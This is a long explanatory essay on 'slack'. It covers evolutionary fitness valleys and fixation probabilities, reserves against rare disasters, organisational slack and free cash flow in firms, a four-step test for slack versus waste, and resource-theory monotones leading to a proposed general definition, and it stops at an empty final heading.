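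Halving every estimate doesn't change the agent's choice, but shrinking less reliable estimates more than others can. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2, so the agent should take the second option. The reply is mathematically correct, and after this adjustment an agent with a correct prior and objective only loses by accepting a lower score.

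Ben-Haim responds by asking where the probabilities come from. Past decisions can sometimes supply them. For example, if the estimates of many similar options had a variance of 2, and the errors are known to have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of 1. *Hierarchical* Bayesian analysis is based on this idea. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one the blogger published a year later use this method.

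A wrong prior gives only partial protection. If the ten options are really equal and the agent still halves its estimates, it overrates its choice by 0.77 instead of 1.54. The prior has to be far more accurate when disasters are rare. If the canal plan scores 0.1 more than the next-best plan, and losing the robot would lower the score by 20, the robot should avoid the canal whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. To choose correctly, it has to distinguish a 0.2% chance from a 1% chance, for a plan it may never have tried. Maximisation tends to lead an agent to plans like this, where its prior has the least evidence behind it.

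In practice the two approaches may recommend the same plan. The owner's best fixed plan is eight deliveries if the chance of a costly delivery is 0.1. If the chance is really 0.2, eight deliveries would score 3.94 and seven would score 6.91. Compared with planning eight, planning seven therefore lowers her score by 0.24 if her figure is right and raises it by 2.97 if the true figure is 0.2. If those are the only two possibilities, a Bayesian who gives the higher figure more than about a 7.5% chance would also choose seven, the robust plan. The owner may be unable to say whether her doubt amounts to 5% or 15%, but she can see that wrongly choosing eight would lower her score much more than wrongly choosing seven.

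## How competition removes slack, and how to tell slack from waste

Competition can remove slack before an agent needs it, because an agent that gives up part of its score for safety can lose to a rival that doesn't. If one firm plans seven deliveries per outing for its robots and another plans eight, the second firm can charge less per parcel. If demanding deliveries later become common, the first firm's robots will get home more often than the second's, but its customers may already have left.

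### A valley between two peaks

Scott Alexander's *Studies On Slack* describes an imaginary planet of eyeless animals. An eye takes three mutations in a fixed order. Each mutation adds a part that makes the animal eat 1% more, and the parts are useless until the animal has all three. An animal with a full eye would outcompete everything around it, but an animal with only one or two parts is slightly worse off than one with none.

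Biologists call this gap a *fitness valley*, where *fitness* means the number of offspring an animal can expect compared with its rivals. If the fittest animal always won, every animal with only the first part would die without descendants before the second part could appear. If luck also plays a role, some of these animals leave descendants, and one of those descendants may eventually have a full eye. Weaker competition can therefore produce fitter animals. But with no competition, an animal with eyes would leave no more offspring than one without, and eyes would not spread. Alexander concludes that an intermediate amount of competition is best.

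### The chance that a costly mutation takes over

A mutation *fixes* when every member of the population carries it. *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (Kimura, 1962) derives a general formula for the chance of this. We can derive the version needed here the same way we derived the insurer's probability of ruin, by finding a quantity whose average never changes.

Suppose the animals are *haploid*, which means that each carries one copy of every gene. Let N be the number of animals, x the share that carry the mutation, and s their relative advantage, which is negative if the mutation is costly. In one generation, selection changes x by sx(1 − x) on average, and luck adds a random change with variance x(1 − x)/N. For small s, the effects of selection and luck on the average of e^(−2Nsx) cancel. A single mutant starts at x = 1/N, where this quantity is e^(−2s).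 If the mutation fixes, with probability P, it ends at e^(−2Ns), and if the mutation dies out, it ends at 1. So

e^(−2s) = P × e^(−2Ns) + (1 − P), which gives P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For a mutation with a 1% disadvantage, s is −0.01:

| Population | Chance that the costly mutation fixes | Chance for a harmless mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 4 in 100 billion | 0.001 |

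If one birth in 100,000 carries the mutation, the wait for it to fix in a population of 100 is about 316,000 generations. A population of 1,000 produces ten times as many mutants, but the wait is 2.4 trillion generations. In *diploid* animals, which carry two copies of each gene, 2N replaces N in the formula's second exponent, so a mutant's chance of fixing in a population of 100 is only 0.0004.

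The formula also gives a measure of a lineage's slack: the disadvantage it can carry before selection reliably eliminates it, which is roughly 1/(2N). A mutation with exactly that disadvantage still fixes 58% as often as a harmless one. A population of 100 therefore tolerates a disadvantage of about 0.5%, and a population of 1,000 only about 0.05%.

The same tolerance weakens selection for useful mutations. In a population of 10, a mutation with a 1% advantage fixes with probability 0.109, hardly more often than a neutral one. Useful mutations are also easier to lose. A population of 100 that has fixed the first part of an eye is still in the fitness valley, so an animal born without that part has a 1% advantage. Its descendants are about seven times as likely to take over as the original mutant's were.

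### Large populations can cross without fixation

*From Bad to Good*, a simulation study of harmful mutations, points out that Kimura's formula assumes nothing else changes in the mutant's lineage before it fixes or dies out. That assumption can fail in a large population. In *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) studied cells on the way to cancer, which mutate from type 0 to type 1 and then to type 2. The population can go from all type 0 to all type 2 without ever being all type 1. A few type 1 cells survive for a while, and one of them produces a type 2 cell whose descendants take over. Biologists call this *stochastic tunnelling*.

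To see how much it helps, take a valley with a single costly step. The intermediate has a 1% disadvantage, the second mutation turns this into a 10% advantage, and each mutation occurs in one birth in 100,000. An intermediate animal leaves 0.99 offspring on average, so its whole lineage contains 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 animals, before it dies out. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the second mutation, and an animal with both has about a 20% chance of founding a lineage that takes over. The first mutant therefore succeeds with probability

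100 × 0.00001 × 0.2 = 0.0002.

This agrees with the formula that *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) uses for intermediates that substantially reduce fitness. One in 5,000 is a small chance, but it is millions of times better than waiting for the intermediate to fix in a population of 1,000.

| Population | Wait for the intermediate to fix | Wait for a successful tunnel | Wait for whichever comes first |
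|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 316,000 generations | 5 million | 300,000 |
| 300 | 6.6 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 2.4 trillion | 505,000 | 505,000 |
| 10,000 | effectively for ever | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Tunnelling becomes the faster route at about 230 animals, and populations slightly larger than that wait longest. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) finds that large populations can cross even wide valleys quickly if the intermediates are nearly harmless.

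Suppose another mutation, just as common as the others, gives an immediate 1% advantage but rules out the better combination. According to Ochs and Desai's formulas, a population of 10 crosses the valley 36% of the time instead of taking this easier improvement. A population of 100 does so about 11% of the time, and a population of 1,000 about 1%. The chance rises again in very large populations, because so many mutants appear that some get both mutations before the easier improvement has spread. Ochs and Desai therefore describe populations of intermediate size as the "greediest". Alexander's "somewhere in the middle" may be right about the strength of competition, but populations of intermediate size are the least likely to cross the valley.

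Relaxed competition still helps a large population, but less than it helps a small population that relies on fixation, where the effect of the intermediate's disadvantage is exponential. In a large population, if that disadvantage were 2%, the intermediate's lineage would average 50 animals instead of 100 and the wait would double. If competition were so intense that every intermediate animal died without offspring, the lineage would consist of one animal and the wait would be about 100 times as long.

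Alexander's eye requires two steps that lower fitness, which makes tunnelling much harder. The first mutant's 100 descendants would have to produce an animal with two parts. That animal's lineage, with a 2% disadvantage, would average 50 animals and would have to produce the third part. The chance of success is about 1 in 10 million, so a population of 1,000 would wait about a billion generations. A population of 100 could fix the parts one at a time in about three million generations, allowing for mutations that undo them. The argument for small and sheltered populations looks stronger for a complicated adaptation.

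All these figures are for asexual animals, where one lineage has to collect every mutation. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) reports that sexual reproduction may speed up or slow the crossing, because it can combine mutations from two parents but can also break up a good combination.

### When a costly shield survives

In the valley example, slack lets a lineage explore. *Studies On Slack* also describes a second imaginary planet, where slack protects against a rare disaster. Occasionally, a solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Shields raise an animal's food needs by 1%, so between flares the unshielded animals outcompete the shielded ones until only a few new mutants have shields. The next flare kills nearly every animal, and the mutants' descendants start to lose their shields again.

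Whether this happens depends on how often flares come. Suppose that shielding reduces an animal's offspring by 1% each generation, and that a flare kills no shielded animals but spares only one unshielded animal in 1,000. Over T generations without a flare, the ratio of shielded to unshielded animals shrinks by a factor of about e^(−0.01T). A flare then multiplies it by 1,000. The ratio comes out ahead if

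1,000 × e^(−0.01T) > 1, which means T < ln(1,000)/0.01, or about 690 generations.

The ratio of shielded to unshielded animals grows almost sevenfold per cycle if a flare comes every 500 generations, so shielded animals take over. If a flare comes every 1,000 generations, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 22 per cycle, and the shields disappear. Selection can preserve the shield without any animal looking ahead, as long as the next flare comes before the burden of carrying the shield has cancelled the benefit from the last one.

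The threshold is far more sensitive to how much the shield lowers fitness than to how severe the flare is. If one unshielded animal in ten survived the flare, a hundred times as many as before, the threshold would fall only to 230 generations. If the shield lowered fitness by 0.1% instead of 1%, the threshold would rise to 6,900.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The population is large, with both types present at the start, and no animal's offspring change type.
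- Flares come at regular intervals and hit everyone.
- The shield works perfectly, and its cost is the same every generation.
- After a flare, both types refill the empty land at the same rates as before, apart from the 1%.

Irregular flares are probably the most important departure from these assumptions. In an infinite population only the average gap between flares would matter, but in a finite one shielding could die out during a long gap, even if flares come often enough on average to favour it. Suppose shielded animals make up half of a population of one million. A gap of about 1,380 generations would reduce them to a single animal, and if flares arrive at random once every 500 generations on average, 6% of gaps are at least that long. Kimura found a similar effect for genes whose advantage fluctuates. If the average advantage is a tenth of the variance, a gene carried by 1% of a large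 population takes over only about 3% of the time. His formula assumes small changes in each generation, so it doesn't cover a flare that kills nearly everyone.

New mutations can preserve the shield in a large population. If one birth in 100,000 gains it, a population of one million will contain about 1,000 shielded animals at any time, enough for the species to survive a flare that kills all the others. In a population of 1,000, a shielded mutant appears only once every 100 generations, and most such lineages last only a few generations. There would probably be no shielded animals when a flare came, and the species would die out.

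The same formula gives a rough idea of when cautious firms survive. Suppose keeping a reserve makes a firm's market share shrink by 1% a year relative to its rivals, and a slump closes half the firms without one. Reserves persist if slumps come more often than once every 69 years. If the share shrinks by 5% a year instead, slumps must come more often than once every 14 years. Real firms can also copy each other or cut their reserves after a few good years, which would probably shorten these intervals.

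### Slack as a group-selection problem

If disasters come less often than the threshold, or a valley is too deep, slack would help the species, but no individual can keep it and still compete. Alexander calls this a problem of *group selection*, meaning selection between whole groups instead of between their members. An animal that competes less hard loses to its neighbours, even if a group of such animals would eventually beat other groups.

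He thinks a solution requires two layers of competition. In the outer layer, groups compete with each other, and each group has rules for its members and some way to enforce them. A human body is a group of cells, and a cancerous cell that divides as fast as it can would leave the most copies of itself in the short run. Bodies suppress cancer by giving all their cells nearly the same genes and by destroying cells that break the rules. Foxes have no common rules, so they breed until they run out of rabbits and then starve.

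Alexander applies the idea to research. A scientist whose job is reviewed every year does best with a stream of fashionable papers, even if a slower programme would lead to an important discovery. If tenure leads to better research, universities that offer it should do better than those that don't. But selection between universities can't be the whole explanation for tenure, because universities existed for centuries before modern tenure, and many adopted it without dying out or being replaced. Academics also campaigned for it for their own protection.

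Alexander also describes an experiment in which scientists rewarded groups of insects for staying small, and the insects responded by eating each other's young. In the original experiment, which the biologist Michael Wade published in 1976, some groups of flour beetles did become more cannibalistic, but others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Selection between groups can therefore produce some restraint, even in animals with no common rules, if the groups differ enough and few animals move between them. Such restraint seems hard to sustain in the wild, where one fast-breeding migrant can undo it.

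A reader commenting on *Studies On Slack* raises a different objection. A chance mutation needs only time, but a researcher has to choose how to use that time. Someone who loves research will use tenure to work on hard problems, while someone who doesn't may spend it playing video games. More slack improves the results only if the person who gets it wants roughly what the group wants.

### Free space in bacteria

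Real organisms seem to keep something in reserve. Christopher Kempes and colleagues modelled how the contents of bacteria vary with cell volume. DNA and membrane take up most of the smallest cells, because these components hardly shrink as the cell does. As cells get larger, they need disproportionately more ribosomes, which make proteins, until the ribosomes no longer fit. The model predicts that the share of free space is largest at a size between these limits. Many well-studied species, including *E. coli*, are close to that size.

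Free space could let a cell add ribosomes and grow faster when food becomes plentiful. It could also keep harmful molecules less concentrated when waste builds up. One conjecture drawn from this is that robust reproducers tend towards slack in a wide range of environments.

The flare calculation suggests why this might be true of bacteria. Food and waste levels can change within hours, so a cell with spare space may benefit from it before its rivals gain much from having none. Such slack could evolve without group selection. But the evidence is weak. The species that biologists study most aren't a random sample, and a medium-sized cell may have free space simply because of how its parts scale, even if the space has no benefit. Some lineages also live at the extremes, such as *Thiomargarita namibiensis*, one of the largest known bacteria, which exceeds the model's upper limit by filling more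 than 90% of its volume with a compartment that needs little maintenance.

A better test would compare related bacteria in stable and changeable environments. If the conjecture is right, those in changeable environments should keep more free space than bacteria of the same size in stable ones.

### What firms call slack

Firms compete too, and their managers can decide how much to hold in reserve. Richard Cyert and James March gave the standard definition of *organisational slack* in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of workers, managers, owners and suppliers, each of whom will leave if they get too little. Slack is the difference between the firm's total resources and the payments needed to keep the coalition together.

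Suppose the baker's business grows until it takes in £500,000 a year. She could keep everyone with £460,000, but she pays slightly higher wages than she has to and charges her oldest customers slightly less. The business has £40,000 of slack, although there may be no money left in the till. If income falls by £30,000, she can stop the extra payments without anyone leaving. Cyert and March thought slack stabilises firms this way, because it builds up in good years and absorbs lost income in bad ones.

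Unlike with an unused reserve, the firm has to take this slack back from people who are already enjoying it. That may be difficult, because workers used to higher wages may leave over a cut to a level they would once have accepted. The definition is also hard to apply, since the baker doesn't know the lowest wage each worker would accept and can find out for certain only by offering too little.

In the standard economic model of a competitive market, organisational slack is zero. A rival whose costs are £40,000 lower can cut its prices, and the baker has to follow or lose her customers. This pressure removes overpayment and idle time, but it also removes the spare resources that would have absorbed the next fall in income. Buyers compare today's prices, and neither slack nor waste makes today's loaf better, so competition penalises both alike until a bad year arrives.

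*Studies On Slack* gives examples of firms that made good use of some protection from competition. After the Second World War, Japan's tariffs gave Toyota time to develop a new way of making cars, and low American tariffs then let those cars compete abroad. Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone monopoly, invented the transistor, and Xerox's research centre developed much of the modern personal computer while the company dominated photocopying. The essay also notes that Xerox wasn't the first to bring such a computer to market, and that monopolies can stagnate.

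These examples don't show that monopolies invent more than competitive industries would. A monopolist employs most of its industry's inventors, so it gets the credit for most of the inventions. If one large firm produces ten inventions a year and ten smaller firms would have produced two each, the monopoly produces five times as many as any one of the smaller firms would have, but the industry produces ten inventions instead of twenty.

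### Whether firms waste resources at all

The economist Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1966 that firms usually get less from their resources than they could. Earlier estimates had put the losses from monopoly pricing at well below 1% of national income. Leibenstein thought far more was lost inside firms, where people don't work as hard or as well as they could unless something forces them to. He called this *X-inefficiency*. One of his examples was a pair of oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. Then new managers took over the weaker refinery, and it began to improve quickly with the same workers.

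George Stigler replied in 1976 that apparent inefficiency is usually output of another kind, which people wanted but the observer didn't count. If the refinery's workers chat for an hour a day, the refinery produces less oil, but the workers have a more pleasant job and may accept lower wages for it. Stigler treated knowledge as a resource, so managers who don't know the best methods lack a resource that may not be worth the effort of acquiring.

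Stigler is right that a low output of one thing doesn't prove waste. But his reply can explain any result, because if every shortfall counts as leisure, comfort or missing knowledge, no refinery could ever be wasteful. The disagreement is easier to resolve once we say whose objective we are using. An hour of chat may benefit the workers and be a pure cost to the owner. Or it may be slack for the owner, if the workers will give up the hour when a pipe bursts.

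X-inefficiency includes useless work as well as idle resources. A worker who spends all day filling in forms that nobody reads is busy, but the owner could stop the forms without losing anything. A search for waste therefore has to include busy people and machines as well as idle ones.

### Cash without good projects

In 1986 Michael Jensen made a similar argument about money. He defined *free cash flow* as the cash a firm has left after funding every project that earns at least its *cost of capital*, the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Shareholders would be better off if the firm paid this money out to them, but managers often prefer to keep it because running a larger firm gives them more power and usually more pay.

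Suppose investors could earn 10% elsewhere, and a manager spends £1 million on a project that will pay £50,000 a year for ever. The project is worth only £500,000, so the shareholders lose half their money. Jensen's main example was the oil industry after prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies had far more cash than their good projects needed, and many spent it on exploration that returned less than the cost of capital, or on buying firms in businesses they knew little about.

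His remedy was heavy borrowing, because interest payments leave managers less money to misspend. But these payments replace dividends, which a firm can cut in a bad year. If it misses an interest payment, its lenders may force it into bankruptcy. Debt therefore reduces both slack and waste, as competition does.

The rules for sizing a reserve can show when a firm should keep the cash. Suppose that a spare £1 million might later fund a project worth £2 million at a time when nobody will lend. Keeping the money would then gain £1 million. If no such project appears, the manager will spend the money on the bad project and lose £500,000. The shareholders should let him keep it if the chance of a good project is above

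0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or one third.

If they could trust him to return unused money, they would lose almost nothing by keeping it in the firm, and a much smaller chance would be enough to justify keeping it. The same cash can therefore be a sensible reserve in one firm and a likely loss in another, depending on who controls it.

### What studies of firms have found

If too little slack prevents experiments and too much leads to careless spending, innovation should be highest in between. Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati tested this in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996) by surveying managers in the subsidiaries of two multinational companies. To measure slack, they asked how much a department's output would fall over the next year if 10% of its staff's time, or 10% of its budget, had to be spent on unrelated work. A smaller expected fall indicated more slack.

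Nohria and Gulati found that departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal, which is the predicted inverted U. Their explanation is that slack encourages people to experiment but also weakens the discipline that stops bad projects.

Their measure has the advantage of tracking consequences rather than bank balances. But it gives the same score to a department with a cushion it would need in a hard year and to one that was spending the money on nothing useful, because either could lose 10% of its budget without harm. The downward part of the curve may therefore come partly from departments where much of the measured slack was waste. Two companies are also a narrow basis for a general law, and the best level of slack may differ between industries.

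Later work has mostly looked at financial performance. A meta-analysis by Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues (2004) found that firms with more slack tended to perform better. This held for cash and other readily available assets, for costs that could be cut, and for unused borrowing capacity. The result counts against the view that spare resources are generally waste, but it is weak evidence that slack causes success, because profitable firms accumulate cash and can borrow more easily. A pooled correlation can also hide an inverted U if few of the firms have so much slack that adding more would hurt performance.

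Studies of smaller firms suggest how slack can have both good and bad effects. Hans Hvide and Jarle Møen (2010) compared Norwegian start-ups by their founders' prior wealth. Profitability rose with wealth across the poorer three quarters of the sample, then fell sharply in the richest quarter. Perhaps the richest founders could afford to run a business for pleasure, which Stigler would count as another kind of output. Bradley, Wiklund and Shepherd (2011) followed firms over six years and found that slack helped growth directly but also made managers less entrepreneurial, which slowed growth. A study that measures only the total effect could find that slack helps, hurts or makes little difference, depending on which effect is stronger in its sample.

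### A test for telling slack from waste

To tell slack from waste, a manager has to look beyond ordinary days. For any resource that seems to be spare, she can go through four steps:

1. Say whose objective counts.
2. List the circumstances that could arise, including rare ones.
3. For each circumstance, work out the best result with the resource and without it.
4. If the results are always the same, the resource is waste. If they ever differ, it is slack, and its value is the average difference, weighted by how likely each circumstance is.

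She can then compare this value with the cost of keeping the resource. Some slack costs more to keep than it is worth, and she should give it up even though it isn't waste.

Suppose the delivery robot has a 130-unit battery but only seven customers, and must choose its plan in advance. It needs 80 units if every delivery is normal and 115 if every delivery is costly, so the last 15 units can't improve any outing.

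| Part of the battery | Gain per outing from having it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 units | about 1.3 deliveries | Slack worth keeping |
| 100 to 115 units | about 0.0035 deliveries | Slack worth very little |
| 115 to 130 units | 0 | Waste |

The middle 15 units matter on only about one outing in 5,700. If carrying the extra weight made the robot lose one customer every 200 outings, the owner would do better without them. But if deliveries could sometimes use 20 units, the last 15 units would no longer be waste. Whether units count as slack or waste depends on which circumstances are on the list, and someone eager to cut costs may leave some out.

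A manager who can't list the circumstances in which a spare resource would be needed may prefer to remove it for a while and see what happens. A short trial is less informative than it seems. Suppose a spare van has a 1 in 50 chance of being needed on any working day. If she takes it out of use for 20 working days, there is a 67% chance that nobody will need it. She would have to take it out of use for about 150 working days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one day when it is needed. A short trial can therefore lead her to mistake slack for waste, just as competition can remove slack during a run of good years.

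It is usually better to simulate the bad day. The baker can ask her neighbour to bake ten loaves one quiet morning, and the van's manager can send out a full day's extra deliveries. Such a drill shows whether the resource would help. A count would miss problems that might prevent this, such as a flat battery in the van or the only person who can drive it being on holiday.

A manager can ask Nohria and Gulati's question twice about people's time and budgets. She first asks what would have happened if her department had lost 10% of its staff's time in an ordinary week, then asks the same about the worst week of the past few years.

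| Loss in an ordinary week | Loss in the worst week | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Output falls | Output falls | Already in use |
| No effect | Output falls | Slack |
| No effect | No effect | Waste, unless worse weeks are possible |

Departments have a reason to exaggerate their answers, so it helps to check them against overtime records and missed deadlines. When the evidence is still unclear, the manager should consider how easily she could reverse the cut. She can rent another van within a day, so she loses little by selling the spare one too soon. A mechanic with twenty years' experience on the machines may take years to replace, so one quiet year isn't enough evidence to let him go.

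## Combining the measures into one definition

The measures so far use different units (loaves, minutes, bits, pounds and deliveries), and they sometimes rank the same two agents differently. Before choosing a general definition, we need to ask whether a single number can measure slack.

### What it means to call slack a resource

Mowshowitz doubted that slack is a resource, partly because someone who can trade for what she needs may not have to own it. Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014), in *A mathematical theory of resources*, build trading into the idea of a resource from the start. They write a + b for having a and b together, and a ≥ b if the agent can convert a into b for free. The main rules are simple:

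- Anything can be converted into itself.
- If a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c.
- If a ≥ b and c ≥ d, then a + c ≥ b + d.

Fritz (2015), in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, points out that a ≥ b can also mean that a can substitute for b. If Alice can cover for Bob at work but he can't cover for her, then Alice ≥ Bob. This reading also applies to Mowshowitz's dress code example. An employee who may wear anything may wear a suit, so permission to wear anything ≥ permission to wear a suit.

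Resources combine in different ways. Two bags of apples add up, but two people who are equally good at arithmetic are no better at it together, so Coecke and colleagues combine skills by taking the higher level. A *catalyst* makes a conversion possible without being used up. The baker needs an oven to turn dough into bread, but she can borrow her neighbour's and return it afterwards. This is why a workaround, such as borrowing, can replace a reserve.

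*The Logic of Resources and Capabilities* (Bílková, Greco and colleagues, 2016) connects resources with options by identifying the power of a resource with the set of outcomes an agent can bring about by using it. Two resources can have more power together than separately, as when two piles of fuel reach a critical mass only if combined. Likewise, ten units of charge can power a delivery that one unit can't.

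Their logic assumes that a combination is at least as powerful as each of its parts, and they note that this fails for some chemical reactions. It can also fail if the agent can't get rid of something. Coecke and colleagues give the example of nuclear waste, which takes other resources to dispose of, so an agent that acquires it ends up with less to spare.

### Why one number may not be enough

A *monotone* is a measure that never rises when an agent makes a free conversion. Requiring a measure of slack to be a monotone rules out some bad ones. Suppose a kiosk on the delivery robot's route sells 2 units of charge for £1. If we measured the robot's slack by adding its spare pounds to its spare units of charge, the robot could increase its slack just by spending its spare money there.

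Suppose the kiosk also buys charge, but pays only £1 for 4 units. One robot has 10 spare units and no money. Another has £3 and no spare charge. The first can sell its charge for only £2.50, and the second can buy only 6 units, so neither can reach the other's position. If slack were a single number, one robot would have to rank at least as high as the other, which would wrongly imply that it could reach the other's position.

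Two numbers are enough to decide every case:

money + charge/4 and money + charge/2.

A robot can convert its holding into another exactly when it scores at least as high on both measures. The first robot scores 2.5 and 5, and the second scores 3 and 3, so neither can convert its holding into the other's. If the kiosk bought and sold at the same price, the two scores would be equal and one would be enough. Spare time would still need its own number, because the kiosk doesn't trade in minutes.

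Coecke and colleagues call a set of monotones *complete* if their values determine whether any given holding can be converted into any other. They prove that a complete set always exists, since we can ask of each possible holding whether the agent could obtain it, but this may require as many questions as there are holdings. According to *Additive monotones for resource theories of parallel-combinable processes with discarding* (2015), complete sets with convenient properties are generally hard to find.

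Fritz proves exactly when one number is enough, if that number must also add up when resources are combined. Roughly, there are three conditions:

1. Of any two holdings, the agent can convert at least one into the other.
2. If a is strictly better than b, then a + c is strictly better than b + c.
3. If a is better than b and b is better than c, then many copies of a are still better than as many copies of b after a small enough share of the a's has been replaced by c's. The same holds in reverse for many copies of c with a few a's mixed in.

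These closely resemble the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to prove that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. The two robots at the kiosk violate the first condition. Slack can also violate the second if we rank holdings by how useful they are. A robot with seven customers does slightly better with 110 units of charge than with 100. But if we add 20 units to each amount, both exceed the 115 units the robot could ever need, and the advantage disappears.

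Fritz notes that the gap between buying and selling prices may close for someone who trades on a large scale and has many kinds of tools. A large company may therefore be able to express most of its slack in money, but a person with a free afternoon and no money can't.

### The strongest general candidate

If no single number works for every purpose, a definition has to say what the slack is for. The strongest general candidate is:

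slack = the largest disturbance, from a stated family, after which the agent can still reach a stated level of value.

The agent must also be able to reach that level of value after every smaller disturbance in the family. Anyone using the definition has to specify the family, a measure of each disturbance's size, and the level of value. If the agent can't reach the level even without a disturbance, its slack is negative, and the size of the shortfall is the smallest improvement in circumstances that would let the agent reach it.

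Suppose the family is extra energy use during an outing, and the level is a number of deliveries followed by a safe return. With 100 units of charge, the robot's slack is 30 units for six deliveries, 20 for seven, 10 for eight, zero for nine and −10 for ten. The robot's slack is therefore undefined until we specify how many deliveries its owner wants.

The family of disturbances should include only those that could happen. With a 130-unit battery and seven customers, the robot therefore has 35 units of slack. Subtraction gives 50, but the last 15 are waste because no disturbance that could happen would use them.

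Chemical engineers already use a measure of this kind, the *flexibility index*, which Ross Swaney and Ignacio Grossmann introduced in 1985. Each uncertain quantity, such as a temperature or a flow rate, has an expected range. The index is the largest factor by which all the ranges can be stretched while the plant still meets its constraints, given that operators can adjust the controls.

The general candidate is a monotone as long as the agent can make its conversions before a disturbance arrives. If the robot can turn a into b, it can survive with a whatever it could survive with b, because it can convert first. But the definition still leaves some agents incomparable, because spare hours give more slack against an illness while spare cash gives more against a broken boiler.

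### Which earlier measures it includes

Many of the earlier measures are special cases:

- For a slack variable, the disturbance is extra use of one resource and the agent can't change its plan. For laxity, the disturbance is a delay.
- For gain and phase margins, the level of value is stability, and the disturbance is an error in the strength or timing of the controller's response.
- The viability kernel for disturbances up to size r contains exactly the states with a slack of at least r.
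- For info-gap robustness, the disturbance is an error in the estimate, and the level is the agent's requirement.
- For Cyert and March's organisational slack, the disturbance is lost income, and the level is keeping everyone in the firm.

Spare capacity in a queue also fits the definition, once someone sets a limit on how long a customer may wait. Suppose a repair desk can handle ten jobs a day and receives eight. In the simplest queue, a job then takes half a day on average, including the wait. If the manager will accept an average of one day, the desk can take nine jobs a day, so its slack is one job a day rather than the two left by subtracting demand from capacity.

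Nohria and Gulati's survey question uses the same relationship in the other direction, by fixing the disturbance and asking how far output would fall.

The general candidate depends on the worst disturbance of each size, so shadow prices, the rules for sizing a reserve, Kreps's menu values, POWER and empowerment are not special cases of it. A shadow price is a rate, and the others depend on averages or on the variety of outcomes. If we know the probabilities of the disturbances, we can translate between some of these measures. For example, the 10 units of slack in the robot's eight-delivery plan correspond to a 96% chance of getting home.

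The general candidate measures protection better than it measures opportunity. LessWrong's entry *Slack* says that slack lets people explore, invest and have fun as well as survive mistakes. But a chance to take an unpaid apprenticeship isn't a disturbance, so savings that would support someone through it may add nothing to their slack under this definition. To include this opportunity, we would have to raise the level of value so that the person can reach it only by accepting the apprenticeship.

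### Scoring the candidates

The baker's seven test cases ask whether a measure

- comes in degrees (*degrees*);
- ignores a ban on fireworks but notices the closure of the hill road (*bans*);
- ignores extra dough when the oven is the bottleneck (*bottlenecks*);
- includes the neighbour's help (*workarounds*);
- can fall when the town lifts a rule and rivals respond (*rivals*);
- excludes waste (*waste*);
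- is something a bounded agent can estimate (*estimation*).

Where a measure can take account of floods and rivals' reactions, the table assumes that it does.

| Candidate | Passes | Fails, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of binding constraints | Bans, bottlenecks, workarounds, rivals, waste | Degrees, estimation: it has no scale |
| Amount left over | Degrees, rivals, estimation | Bans, workarounds: it misses the hill road and the neighbour. Bottlenecks, waste: it includes surplus dough |
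| Shadow price | Bottlenecks | Degrees, bans, workarounds, waste: at a known optimum, everything spare has a price of zero. Rivals: loosening a limit never has a negative price. Estimation: she must find the best plan first |
| Width of the plateau | Degrees, bottlenecks, workarounds, rivals, estimation | Bans: closing the hill road lowers the plateau without narrowing it. Waste: it includes room for slips she could never make |
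| Laxity at the bottleneck | Degrees, bottlenecks, rivals, estimation | Bans, workarounds: it misses the hill road and the neighbour. Waste: it includes minutes that nothing could ever use |
| Margin of a fixed plan, including info-gap robustness | Degrees, bottlenecks, rivals, estimation | Bans, workarounds: the plan uses neither the hill road nor the neighbour. Waste: it includes protection against impossible disturbances |
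| Clearance | Degrees, bans, bottlenecks, workarounds, rivals | Waste: it includes whatever is left after the worst possible day. Estimation: the computation grows too fast with the number of variables |
| Organisational slack | Degrees, rivals | Bans, workarounds: it misses the hill road and the neighbour. Bottlenecks, waste: it includes money with no good use. Estimation: she doesn't know the lowest wage each worker would accept |
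| Number of options | Degrees, workarounds, estimation | Bans, bottlenecks, waste: it includes things she would never do with fireworks or surplus dough. Rivals: lifting a rule only adds options |
| Kreps's menu value | Bans, bottlenecks, workarounds, waste | Degrees: it only ranks menus. Rivals: a larger menu is never worse. Estimation: she must list her future tastes |
| Empowerment | Degrees, workarounds, rivals | Bans, bottlenecks, waste: it includes every difference she could detect, useful or not. Estimation: looking far ahead takes too much computing |
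| POWER | Degrees, workarounds, rivals | Bans, bottlenecks, waste: it includes goals she doesn't have. Estimation: she must solve her planning problem for each goal |
| Average gain from a reserve | All except estimation | Estimation: she needs a probability and a best response for every circumstance |
| General candidate | All except estimation | Estimation: she must know what she could still achieve after each disturbance |

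The tests don't catch every fault. Clearance and plateau width both do well in the table, but a robot that never leaves the depot scores highest on clearance, and a prisoner in an empty cell scores highest on plateau width. The general candidate avoids both problems because it requires a level of value that neither the robot nor the prisoner can reach.

Under the combined definition, the worst kind of disturbance can hide how much slack an agent has against the others. Suppose the baker's family of disturbances includes a power cut that would stop every oven in town, and she treats it as equal in size to five late orders. Her slack is then four orders, and a faster oven won't raise it. She would do better to calculate separate figures for late orders and power cuts.

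### The case that slack adds nothing

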